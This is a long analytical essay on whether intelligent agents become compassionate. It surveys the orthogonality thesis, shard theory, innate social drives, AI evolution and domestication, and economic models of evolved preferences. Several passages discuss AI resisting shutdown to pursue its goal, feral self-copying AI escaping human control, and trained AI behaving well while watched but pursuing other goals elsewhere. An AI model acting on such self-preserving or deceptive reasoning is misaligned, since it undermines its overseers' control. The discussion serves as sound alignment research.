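Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis relies on a narrow idea of intelligence. They examine a standard argument that AI endangers humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept each premise, but in a different sense of "intelligence". The first concerns general intelligence like ours, only greater, which an AI would need to outmanoeuvre humanity. The second is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

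They illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the usual story of AI risk, such a program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled basis for this limit. A program that can look beyond the game and consider its power supply should also be able to consider its goal. People do this, and sometimes change their goals as a result.

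They consider two ways to defend the standard argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They reply that anyone who relies on this claim should say so and argue for it. The second is that the AI would see what was right but not be motivated by it. They think this would need its own argument. They don't conclude that a reflective AI would be safe. They concede that they may be mistaken, that purely instrumental AI could still do catastrophic damage, and that there are even some ethical arguments for human extinction that a superintelligence might come to accept.

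A better answer than either of these is that an agent can reflect on its goals and still keep them, because it needs some standard to judge them by and its existing goals provide one. A paperclip maximiser that asked whether it should care about people would calculate that caring leads to fewer paperclips. It could reach this conclusion while understanding that people think some things matter more than paperclips. Müller and Cannon themselves note that we often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. A person who gives up a career to look after a sick parent is judging one thing they care about by another, but an agent with a single goal has no other goal to judge it by. Reflection is therefore most likely to lead to compassion in an agent that already cares about somebody.

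Heylighen offers a different argument against the orthogonality thesis, based on what AI researchers call the frame problem. An agent in the real world cannot examine every consequence of every action, so it needs some way of telling which ones are relevant. Heylighen points out that even someone buying an ordinary product might care about two dozen things, such as price, safety and sustainability. Even if each criterion could only be met or missed, there would be 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations to rank, and real criteria come in degrees and affect one another. He concludes that no physical computer could work out a complete utility function, the formula that scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it. An intelligence without values would therefore be unable to tell which possibilities matter. He says language models avoid this problem because they absorb values from human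 writing.

The argument counts against one picture of a superintelligence as a perfect calculator with a single arbitrary goal. It gives some reason to expect workable minds to have many rough values, but those values need not be compassionate. Wolves and chess masters also have an excellent sense of what is relevant, and they don't acquire it by caring about their prey or opponents. Like people, an agent can pursue a cruel goal without scoring every outcome. A language model could also learn what matters to people without caring about it.

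## The view that history and construction decide, not the level of agency

On the fifth view, any agent's compassion comes from its design and what it later learns, so no level of intelligence produces compassion or rules it out. For example, a language model can learn what matters to people, but whether it also cares about those things may depend on how its makers trained it.

The claim that an agent's values have causes in its past is uncontroversial. People who hold this view go further by saying which causes matter and whether a designed agent could have them without millions of years of evolution, and they disagree a good deal about both.

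### Three ways of making an agent

An agent can come from natural selection, from a programmer who writes its rules, or from training, which adjusts the internal numbers, or weights, of a neural network.

| | Natural selection | Hand specification | Machine training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | The program's code | The network's weights |
| What drives the change | Differences in reproduction | The maker's judgement of what the code should do | A score, such as a prediction error or a reward |
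| How often feedback arrives | About once a generation | Whenever the maker tests the program | At every training step |
| Foresight | None | The maker's | The makers' when they choose the data and the score, but none in the adjustments themselves |
| Learning afterwards | Many animals learn all their lives, while their genomes stay the same | Only if the maker writes in a way to learn | Usually the weights stay fixed in use, unless the makers resume training |

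To specify compassion by hand, someone would have to define in code what suffering is, who can suffer and how much each sufferer counts, and nobody has managed this. Training avoids this problem because people can score examples of kind behaviour without defining kindness. But they can score only the behaviour they see, so a network that helps because it cares gets the same mark as one that acts the same way to please the scorer. The makers can therefore foresee the data and the score much better than the motives that result.

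### Values formed within a lifetime

Most animals also learn, and learning is far faster than selection. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope gives a rough estimate of the difference. If a human brain updates itself twice a second over a twenty-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to slightly alter the species' genes once. Pope concludes that AI training is much more like a person's learning than like evolution.

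In *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on how values form, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) proposed that human values consist of "shards", which are learned influences on decisions that some situations activate and others don't. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from a research centre where Alex Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The person's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough such episodes, the person has a friendship shard that favours similar plans whenever friends are involved.

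An important part of the theory is the claim in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it but need not become what the person wants. Someone who learned this way could want a friend to be happy as an end, even though a reward in their own brain produced the wish.

On this theory, evolution supplied a learning process and some reward circuits, and each person's values grow out of their experience. The fair comparison for a network in training is therefore a child, not a species. If ordinary childhoods reliably produce people who care about somebody, researchers can study how that happens and try to reproduce it.

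Some evidence suggests that people can learn to care in this way. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which people came to care more about someone after that person's happiness had coincided with their own rewards. The effect was subtle but continued after the rewards stopped. Shard theory would predict this, but the participants already had ordinary social feelings, so the experiment can't show that reward would produce care in a mind that started with none.

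The theory may also treat learning as too local. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares it with research in psychology and neuroscience, and objects that it resembles conditioning and leaves out top-down influences on what people value. A person who reads a book about factory farming and stops eating meat changes their behaviour in many situations at once, without having been rewarded separately in each. Shards might still explain why the book affected that reader and not another.

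### The drives that learning starts from

The friendship example starts with a smile that already feels good, and shard theory has to explain why it does. Steven Byrnes, who doubted that empathy could survive as a by-product of learning, thinks the good feeling comes from a specific innate drive.

Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, uses "innate drive" for a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that sends reward signals. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. On this account, a wish for a friend's happiness can be a final preference, but the brain will unlearn it unless the drive keeps rewarding it. The Dornsife result counts slightly against this claim because the participants' concern outlasted the rewards, though their ordinary social drives may have begun rewarding it instead.

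Byrnes calls the drive behind compassion Sympathy Reward. It makes us feel pleasure when a friend or someone we admire seems happy, and displeasure when that person seems to suffer. He suspects that the same circuit also produces spite, because it has a setting for friend or enemy. When the setting is "enemy", the other person's suffering feels good. When the other person is thinking about us, the circuit makes us want a friend's approval or want to pick a fight with an enemy. The nurse and the torturer in the earlier comparison could then be equally perceptive and have the same circuit, with opposite settings for the person in front of them.

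To work, such a drive has to respond to a friend's pain, but people learn to recognise that pain, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will represent it. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches a solution, suggesting that the brain starts from crude innate cues, including visual ones, and that other circuits learn to connect them with richer concepts. A friend's presence triggers the reaction directly, and eventually the thought of her does too.

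Byrnes uses a spider to explain why this matters. Suppose an innate alarm goes off only while a big spider is in view. A frightened person could then feel better by closing their eyes, and would soon learn not to worry about unseen spiders. He thinks the brain prevents this by letting thoughts of a nearby spider trigger the same innate alarm. If sympathy works the same way, the thought of a friend ill in another country keeps hurting, and ordinary learning does not wear the concern away.

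Sympathy Reward also gives people a reason to avoid noticing suffering. They can look away, tell themselves the sufferer is fine, or come to see the sufferer as unimportant, as an enemy or as hardly a person. Byrnes is more puzzled that anyone attends to a suffering friend at all. He thinks people do so partly because they enjoy imagining how admirable their compassion looks. If so, a desire for approval helps sustain concern for others, and an engineer who copied only the sympathy would get a different result. Sympathy alone would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually stops people from doing such things.

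Sociopaths are the best human evidence for this view, since they can reason well and still care very little about others. In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy basically to weak approval and sympathy rewards. He thinks the wish to dominate comes from another drive, which may be strong in the same people. This explanation is a hypothesis, and so is the circuit he proposes for these rewards, which he pieced together from many separate findings. If something like that circuit exists, researchers could work out how it operates and give a machine a similar reward function without repeating the evolution that produced it. Byrnes recommends this research but does not claim it would certainly make an AI safe.

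### How exact the recipe has to be

Soares argued that human niceness depends on so many details of human history and brain design that a different mind would probably lack it. A researcher who had reviewed most of the shard theory essays agreed that niceness will not happen by default and that its human form came from particular conditions. But the reviewer argued that niceness can still have a basin of attraction, meaning a range of starting points from which learning leads to roughly the same result.

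According to the reviewer, ancestral conditions affect people today only through the minds they produced, so someone who understood those minds could ignore the conditions. If empathy requires a brain to model other people with the machinery it uses for itself, engineers have learned one design requirement. Another commenter pointed out that the Wright brothers studied birds and did not have to evolve them again. The reviewer still thought that getting an AI to care in any form about other agents for their own sake was one of the hard parts of the problem.

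One objection was that the human recipe isn't good enough. People are mostly kind to one another, but few are vegans, and a powerful AI might treat people as people treat animals. A supporter of shard theory replied that picking the nicest person out of n people takes log₂ n bits of selection, because each bit halves the field. A sceptic guessed that perhaps one person in a billion could be trusted never to abuse weaker creatures. Finding that person would take about 30 bits, which the supporter considered a small amount of optimisation.

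The calculation measures the distance from an ordinary human to an unusually kind one, not the distance from an untrained network to an ordinary human. The first distance may well be short, since both people already have human social drives. The reviewer's basin is equally hard to use until somebody finds its edges, and the only minds known so far to have reached the bottom started with animal brains.

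### Machines without selfish ancestors

Some people expect AI to be harmless because it has no evolutionary past. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says that AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answers that AI systems do evolve. Natural selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction that depend on inherited traits. AI models vary, new versions descend from old ones, and companies abandon the versions that lose in the market. Since selection tends to produce selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI.

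Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development could meet those conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets them all, yet breeders have produced many meek and friendly dogs by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. They think only blind selection favours selfishness by default, and that AI is still a domesticated species. Domesticated AI could still be unsafe in their view, since an army could breed it for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that went feral, copying themselves and competing without human control, could become very dangerous.

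In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with dogs too comforting. They draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. But they point out that farmers selected animals for things like fur and milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, and people's control depends on being more intelligent than what they control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. This is a poor test because a chess program, as his own paper with Friederich points out, has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, while a general agent might.

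The argument also covers only drives that an agent would inherit. An AI might protect itself simply because it can't achieve its goal if someone turns it off. Boudry considers this reasoning speculative, and he and Friederich set it aside in their paper. Their case against evolved selfishness therefore does not show that an AI would never act selfishly.

If Boudry and Friederich are right about inherited drives, compassion loses its usual source as well. They note that altruism evolves in nature when it benefits kin or when favours are returned, and that Hendrycks thinks neither condition is likely to hold for advanced AI. An agent with no ancestors that fought over food, or whose young died when neglected, would start with neither a hunger for power nor any tenderness toward the helpless. Boudry says that an intelligent entity might have no aims at all and do nothing.

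Breeding could fill the gap only if breeders selected for the right trait. Dog breeders started from wolves, which already lived in packs and cared for their pups, so they could redirect an existing attachment toward people. AI developers have no such attachment to start from, and much of what they want is obedience. Boudry mentions a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that has been bred to want to be eaten, and suggests that AI should be about as willing to let people switch it off. The cow is unselfish, but nothing in the scene suggests that it cares what happens to the diners.

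### Whether makers get what they aim for

Makers who do aim for compassion may still fail to produce it. In an edited chat transcript, Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander discuss a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", since both lessons fit the punishments equally well. Alexander asks why most children seem to develop at least some real aversion to stealing, and why an AI would not.

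Yudkowsky answered that children are born with much of what they need to learn morality. Some animals grow thicker coats in cold weather, but the cold does not contain the instructions for making fur. A coat that responds to temperature takes more inherited machinery than one that grows regardless. He thinks human morality similarly comes from innate parts, which the right upbringing assembles. The Soviet Union tried to raise a new kind of person, and in his view it failed because children lacked the necessary parts. A network without the human parts might learn something else from the same praise and punishment.

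Yudkowsky also estimated how much information the genome could contain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. If 90 per cent is junk and a tenth of the remainder wires the brain, about 7.5 megabytes have to set up a brain with 100 trillion connections. Evolution searched among these compact genomes one mutation at a time, whereas gradient descent adjusts an enormous network directly. Yudkowsky thinks the two searches find different things. A small genome favours simple tricks that reuse existing machinery, such as wincing at a neighbour's injury, and a large network is not under the same pressure to be compact.

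Alexander proposed a simpler explanation of the honest child. A five-year-old is bad at judging when he will get caught, so "never steal" works better for him than "steal only when you won't get caught", and he never reconsiders the rule later. Yudkowsky agreed that children might learn some rules this way, but not this one. He cited experiments in which people solve a logic puzzle more easily when it involves catching a cheat than when it uses abstract symbols, which suggests that humans have built-in machinery for reasoning about cheating.

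Alexander then asked why engineers couldn't observe how evolution implemented morality and build an AI the same way. Yudkowsky replied that nothing anyone does with gradient descent on a huge network will produce an evolved human with a childhood. This is probably true, but the shard theorists' reviewer would say Yudkowsky demands too much, since a machine could care about someone without being a copy of a person. Alexander's own explanation of their disagreement is more damaging to shard theory. In humans, evolution and childhood are separate stages with separate methods of learning, while in AI a single process has to do both jobs. If a child is the fair comparison for a network, it matters that a child is born with reward circuits and that the network's makers have to supply the equivalent.

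### How far evolution counts as evidence

Yudkowsky and others often cite human evolution as a warning. Natural selection rewarded only reproduction, yet people use contraception. If training works similarly, an AI could behave well while its makers are watching and pursue other goals in new situations.

Pope thinks the usual account, in which evolution trained people on the savannah and then deployed them in cities, misdescribes what happened to humans. People never stop learning, and each generation begins again with a new brain. Someone who grew up with cheeseburgers learned their tastes with cheeseburgers already around. That person and a Pleistocene hunter are two separately trained systems, so comparing them is weak evidence of how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

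Pope makes a similar argument about the "sharp left turn", a predicted point when AI abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods for keeping AI safe stop working. Human abilities did leap ahead of evolution. Pope's explanation is that death erased nearly everything each generation had learned until culture began to carry some of it forward. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would have advanced roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers do not train a learner for billions of steps and then delete it to make one small change to its design. Pope concludes that evolution should have no place in forecasts of AI development, even as an illustration.

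*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", because explaining one development in human history does not make the rest of that history irrelevant. The same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. The reply is right about the general inference, since Pope has shown that one mechanism is missing from AI training, but his conclusion requires all the relevant mechanisms to be missing. At least one seems to be present in both evolution and AI training. Both processes reward what an agent does, and both can leave it wanting something that merely accompanied the reward.

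Evolution is therefore good evidence that an optimising process can produce an agent with aims unlike the process's own criterion, but poor evidence about how often training will do so, because the two processes differ in nearly every row of the comparison above. Evolution's record also includes compassion as well as indifference, since sending money to strangers on other continents is as much a case of evolution missing its target as using contraception.

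## When selection builds a motive instead of a reflex or a calculation

A bird might feed its chick because an open beak triggers feeding, because it wants the chick to live, or because it has worked out that the chick carries its genes. Natural selection would favour any of these mechanisms that kept enough chicks alive, but only the bird that wants its chick to live has anything like compassion. The five views differ on when selection would build such a motive. Levin and his colleagues expect it to grow out of simple responses. On the parental-care view, it comes from the need to care for helpless young, while Yudkowsky and Soares trace it to a limited ability to calculate. Philosophers, economists and biologists have tried to specify these conditions more precisely.

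### When a preference does better than a drive

Spurrett remarks in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that nobody expects evolved minds to be "disinterested epistemologists". An animal gains nothing from knowing about the world unless something in it also sets priorities among the things it could do.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that most animals can set these priorities with drives, such as thirst, which signal that the body has moved away from the state it needs. Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) sets out Sterelny's reasoning. Many organisms profit from deceiving others, such as predators that copy a firefly's mating flash to attract a meal. But the parts of one body all benefit when it reproduces, so selection should make the signals between them reliable. A built-in order of priority can settle conflicts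 between drives. Sterelny therefore asks what an animal would gain from having preferences about drinks when it already feels thirst. He thinks preferences help when an animal has many possible actions or needs that its ancestors never faced. In his view, only hominids and perhaps a few other species act on preferences, and even humans do so incompletely.

Spurrett objects that the body's signals are less reliable than Sterelny supposes. Artificial sweeteners, for example, set off receptors that evolved to detect digestible sugar. Even a perfect signal of need may not be enough to determine what an animal should do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and each option has different drawbacks. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), Spurrett adds that a fixed order of priority rules out trade-offs. If any threat outranks any meal, the animal will abandon a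 feast at a faint rustle. But when experimenters offered rats a choice between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system, the rats traded one off against the other. Spurrett concludes that selection will tend to favour preferences when an animal has many possible actions with different benefits and drawbacks, as long as the machinery does not require too many resources.

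Fixed rules can still protect offspring without the parent needing to value them. Spurrett describes sea slugs that eat almost anything and would eat their own eggs if they didn't release a hormone during laying that suppresses feeding.

Sterelny's argument is weakest for the needs of others. A parent can't sense its chick's hunger directly, so it has to infer it from cues, and one cue can have several causes. A baby may cry because it is hungry, cold or ill, and a parent with only a drive to feed it would keep offering milk to a feverish child. Even if thirst works well as a drive, there is a good case for something more flexible in parental care.

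A preference in Spurrett's sense only ranks actions by expected value, and he thinks some insects plausibly have such preferences. A rat could rank fetching its pup above eating without any idea of the pup's welfare. Preferences make flexible help possible, but compassion also requires the preference to be about the other animal.

### Why animals don't simply want descendants

In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, the economist Arthur Robson (2001) asks why selection would supply preferences when it could fix the right response to each situation. He answers that animals face situations too new or too complicated for fixed responses. He compares selection and the animal to an employer and a worker who each know something the other doesn't. An animal can see where food is this season, which changes too quickly for its genes to track. But it can't easily discover how a balanced diet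 affects its number of surviving young, which generations of selection have, in effect, tested. It therefore makes sense for an animal to inherit its tastes and learn how to satisfy them.

Preferences can also be simpler to encode than separate responses. Suppose an animal may have to choose between any two of N foods. A separate response for every pair requires N(N − 1)/2 instructions, while a preference for each food requires only N values and some way of comparing them. Going from 10 foods to 100 raises the number of instructions from 45 to 4,950, but the number of values only from 10 to 100.

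One reason animals want food or healthy young, instead of as many descendants as possible, is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine an animal with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. The animal tries each once, commits to whichever did better and chooses at random if they tie. It picks A two times in three, so it averages about 1.56 offspring from its final choice. An animal born with a preference for A always chooses A and averages 1.67.

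Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, gives a more general result. He considers animals that choose repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds. If their preferences match how much each outcome adds to expected offspring, a simple rule lets them adapt quickly without any beliefs about probability. Conversely, any rule that is optimal whatever the odds would make an animal behave as if it had exactly those preferences.

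Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson offers no evidence that our ancestors faced problems like these. This is a fair criticism of the models as history. But the problem of small samples doesn't depend on gambles, and it is especially serious for parents. A mother could lose all her infants while learning what happens when she ignores their cries.

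### Motives that make up for misjudgement

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out when an agent does better by valuing an intermediate outcome, such as eating, as an end in itself. Their agent makes a single choice, whether to accept or reject an option. Accepting and rejecting each have some probability of success, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent receives a noisy signal about each probability and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates.

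This restriction is essential because an agent that interpreted every signal correctly would need no further guidance. Samuelson and Swinkels think inheritance can't provide that much knowledge. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but it is far harder for selection to build a brain that knows everything vitamin A does for the body.

Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. Accepting the option may also have a value of its own, y. If δ is the agent's estimate of how much accepting would raise its chance of success, it accepts when

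y + δ > 0

When y is zero, the agent values the option only as a means to success. When y is positive, it also wants the option for its own sake. Let Δ be the amount by which accepting really raises the chance of success. The best value of y then satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

The left side is the average true benefit of accepting when the agent is exactly undecided. If it is positive, agents that like the option slightly more succeed more often, so selection increases y. If it is negative, selection reduces y. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true benefit tends not to fall as the agent's estimate rises, so small changes in y lead to its best value. That value is zero only if an agent that sees no difference between its options is right on average.

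Samuelson and Swinkels mostly discuss food and sex, but the numbers from one of their examples can also illustrate care. Suppose a mother animal finds a stray pup and must decide whether to carry it back to the nest. If she carries it, its chance of survival is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and she can judge this chance perfectly. If she leaves it, its chance is always 1/3, but her estimate is a random number between 0 and 1. When her two estimates are equal, the pup's chance averages 1/2 if she carries it and is 1/3 if she leaves it, so she should carry it. The best value of y, the amount added to her estimate for carrying, is 1/3.

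| The mother | Value she puts on carrying the pup for its own sake | Pup's average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudges the danger of leaving it | 0 | 50% |
| Misjudges the danger of leaving it | 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Understands both chances perfectly | 0 | 55.6% |
| Understands both chances perfectly | 1/3 | 50% |

The extra motive helps a mother who misjudges, but it harms one who understands, because it would make her carry even the pups that would be safer left alone. Samuelson and Swinkels show more generally that an agent that fully understands the causes and probabilities in its world does strictly better if it wants only the largest expected number of descendants than if it also wants intermediate things. A mother who wanted only that would protect her pup just as a means to having descendants.

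The model also suggests which things an animal will want for their own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a creature that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it doesn't also need to enjoy courtship. Similarly, an animal that doesn't understand what infants need might have to enjoy licking and warming them. One that can work out why an infant is crying could instead want the infant to be well and figure out how to help. A wish for another's welfare therefore suits an agent that understands how to help but not how helping affects its reproduction. This makes the claim that compassion belongs to a middle range of minds more precise.

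The advantage of such a motive need not shrink steadily as understanding improves. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, an agent's information about accepting an option goes from useless to perfect, while its information about rejecting it stays useless. The best value of y falls from at least 1 to 2/3, still far from zero. In another, the agent faces two situations and needs a correction only in the one where it has better information. The need for a correction depends on how wrong the agent is when it is undecided, and greater knowledge may not fix that error. The theorem also covers only which motives selection favours, not whether existing ones last.

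Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why a motive may be stronger when its object is in view. They argue that our ancestors probably judged whether a hunt was worthwhile more reliably than whether to eat food in front of them. Selection could therefore make it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten while letting people decide calmly whether to go hunting. In one example, the best design gives the agent a bonus of 1/8 for accepting the option anywhere and a penalty of 1/4 for refusing it when it is in view. If concern for others works in a similar way, someone who walks past an injured stranger may feel worse than if they had taken another street, even though the stranger is no worse off.

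Their comparison of snakes and mushrooms helps explain how stubborn such feelings should be. Suppose each walk through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest sick. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat it survive and learn of their mistake. Selection should therefore make the fear of snakes more stubborn than the fear of mushrooms. A parent's alarm at a crying baby may be hard to argue away for the same reason, since a parent who wrongly thought the baby was safe might learn of the mistake only when the baby died.

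### The child's welfare or the parent's pleasure

Robson thinks of utility as pleasure. If he is right, perhaps the mother who fetches her pup wants only to feel better. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that selection would probably have given parents a direct desire for their children's welfare as well.

A parent who ultimately wants only pleasure has to notice that the child is in trouble, feel bad about it and believe that helping is the way to feel better before they will help. A parent who wants the child to be well for its own sake can act as soon as they notice the trouble. The pleasure-seeker can fail at either extra step, by being too exhausted to feel distressed or by finding that a drink brings relief faster than comforting the child. If each extra step worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the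 pleasure-seeker would respond only about 90 per cent as often as the other parent.

Sober and Wilson compare the two parents to bacteria that oxygen would kill. If deeper water usually has less oxygen, a bacterium could survive by swimming downward, but one that detected oxygen itself would make fewer mistakes. They also argue that two controls are better than one, so they expect parents to want both pleasure and their children's welfare. The desire for the children's welfare should be easy to evolve, because even a pleasure-seeking parent must be able to want the child to be well as a means to pleasure.

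The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that Sober and Wilson treat the pleasure-seeker's belief about helping as an ordinary belief that evidence could change. Minds also seem to contain inborn assumptions that experience hardly affects. If selection had made it an inborn assumption that helping the child is the way to feel better, a pleasure-seeking parent could help the child just as reliably as an altruistic one.

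Stich's objection shows that reliability alone can't establish that altruistic desires evolved, but not that parents are egoists. The egoist's fixed belief would have to be strong enough to keep the parent from preferring the drink even after several drinks had eased the distress. A parent who kept helping under those conditions would behave so much like someone who wanted the child to be well that egoism would explain very little. The two kinds of parent differ most when they can end their own distress without helping.

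In *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2018), the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz distinguish two kinds of final desire to help and argue that they are adaptive under different conditions. In classical altruism, the helper acts at least partly for the other's sake. This is adaptive when helping certain others, most obviously dependent offspring, is reliably advantageous from one generation to the next, so that nobody has to learn whom to help. In nonclassical altruism, the desire is also final, but the helper acts for their own sake. This is adaptive when individuals can learn whom it is advantageous to help, as they might with allies who differ from place to place.

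Only classical altruism fits the definition of compassion used here. If Piccinini and Schulz are right, compassion is most likely to evolve where the benefit of helping stays stable for many generations, and friendships might begin with the other kind of motive. But their distinction depends on what "for the other's sake" adds to a desire that is already final, and this difference would be hard to observe. An agent with a learned attachment to a friend might also come to value the friend's welfare for its own sake.

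### Preferences when like meets like

Helping can spread when helpers mostly benefit other helpers, and a similar principle applies to preferences. Alger summarises a research approach in which individuals act on evolved preferences, and their actions determine their evolutionary success. In 2013, she and the economist Jörgen Weibull asked which preferences would survive if people interacted in pairs and couldn't see what their partners wanted.

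They found that selection favours a mixture of self-interest and a moral concern. Someone with these preferences scores each action as

(1 − κ) × my payoff + κ × my payoff if we both acted this way

The value of κ that survives selection equals the chance that a person with a rare preference meets someone who shares it. κ is zero if pairs form at random, so people care only about their own payoff, and it is higher if people tend to meet others like themselves.

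In the earlier game, two altruists get 11 each, two selfish people get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the altruist gets 0 and the selfish person 20. If κ is 0.7, cooperating with a cooperator scores 11, while cheating scores 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5. Cooperating with a cheat scores 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, while cheating scores 5. The person therefore cooperates in both cases. A person cooperates whatever the partner does only if κ is at least 0.6.

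This is strong evidence that selection need not produce purely selfish preferences, even when people don't know each other's preferences. But Alger and Weibull's moral person asks something like Kant's question, what would happen if everyone acted this way, and the formula gives no weight to the partner's suffering. The formula therefore explains a sense of fairness or duty better than compassion.

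### Feelings that others can recognise

If partners can recognise one another's motives, caring can be an advantage even when pairs would otherwise form at random. The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He treats emotions as commitments, which work because people can't switch them off when they become inconvenient. A person who would feel terrible about cheating a friend will stay honest even when cheating is safe. They give up what they could have gained each time, but this makes them a valuable partner if others can tell what they are like. Frank thinks people often can, because blushes, tone of voice and some facial expressions are hard to fake.

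Robson contrasts Frank's view with that of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who thinks emotions help people choose well for themselves. In an experiment by Damasio and his colleagues, people drew cards from four decks, two of which led to losses overall. Healthy people began to favour the better decks before they could say why. People with damage to part of the frontal lobes continued to draw from the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were worse. A correct calculation may therefore not be enough to guide human behaviour without feeling. This may be true only of human brains, whereas Frank's argument applies to any agents that can recognise one another's motives.

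Frank expects some cheats to persist alongside trustworthy people. In his simple model, two cooperators get 4 each and two cheats get 2 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Cooperators can give up 1 to check potential partners, which guarantees them another cooperator and leaves them with 3. If they don't check, they get an average of 4h, where h is the fraction of cooperators in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when h is below 3/4. Once cooperators are more common than that, they stop checking and cheats do well again. The population settles at about three-quarters cooperators.

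### A calculator against a friend

In this example with invented numbers, a caring agent never cheats its partners, while a calculator cheats whenever it thinks cheating is safe. Cheating is actually safe in a fraction q = 5 per cent of encounters, and brings a gain of g = 4 in each of them. The calculator therefore gains an average of qg = 0.2 per encounter.

It also pays a cost k to calculate in every encounter. With probability e per encounter, it misjudges the situation and loses a partnership worth L = 60. Caring does better if

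k + eL > qg

Suppose the burden of running the calculator, k, is 0.1 and its chance of making a mistake, e, is 0.01. The calculator then loses 0.1 + 0.01 × 60 = 0.7 per encounter, which is more than the 0.2 it gains, so selection favours caring. If k and e are both ten times smaller, the loss falls to 0.01 + 0.001 × 60 = 0.07, which is less than the gain, so selection favours the calculator.

The result changes again if partners can recognise calculators and withhold benefits worth 0.3 per encounter from them.

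| Case | Calculator's costs per encounter | Its gain from safe cheating | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor calculator that nobody recognises | 0.7 | 0.2 | Caring |
| Good calculator that nobody recognises | 0.07 | 0.2 | Calculating |
| Good calculator that partners recognise | 0.37 | 0.2 | Caring |

With the good calculator's k of 0.01, an unseen calculator does better than a friend only if it makes a damaging mistake less often than about once in 316 encounters. The sums leave out what carers lose to people who exploit them, and including those losses would make calculation look better still.

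Selection can therefore favour a caring motive because foresight is limited, but this reason disappears once calculation is accurate enough and needs few enough resources. Selection can also favour a caring motive because partners can read an agent's motives, and this reason remains as intelligence grows. Even a perfect calculator, with k and e both at zero, would do worse than a caring agent if partners withheld more than 0.2 per encounter from it.

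Caring keeps its advantage only if partners recognise calculators fairly reliably, though they can miss some. At a penalty of 0.3, they would have to recognise the good calculator in at least 43 per cent of encounters and a perfect one in at least two-thirds. As with lying and its detection, if calculators get better at pretending to care, partners have to get better at recognising them for the advantage to last.

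Partners must also be looking for care in particular. A trading partner needs to know only that the goods will arrive, so the readable reasoning that Soares described would be enough. Someone choosing a companion for a dangerous journey has more reason to look for compassion, because they may be injured, unable to repay help, and in need of something neither of them thought to promise.

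## Where caring for others appears among animals

Models can show when a caring motive would help an animal's genes to spread, but not that any animal has one. Experimenters can't observe motives directly, so they have to set up situations in which an animal that cares about a companion would behave differently from one that doesn't.

### What would show concern

An animal that frees a companion from a trap may want the companion's distress to end, but there are at least four other explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

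| Why the animal might help | What it should then do |
|---|---|
| It has caught the companion's distress and wants relief | Leave, if leaving is easier than helping |
| It wants company | Stop helping if the two will stay apart afterwards |
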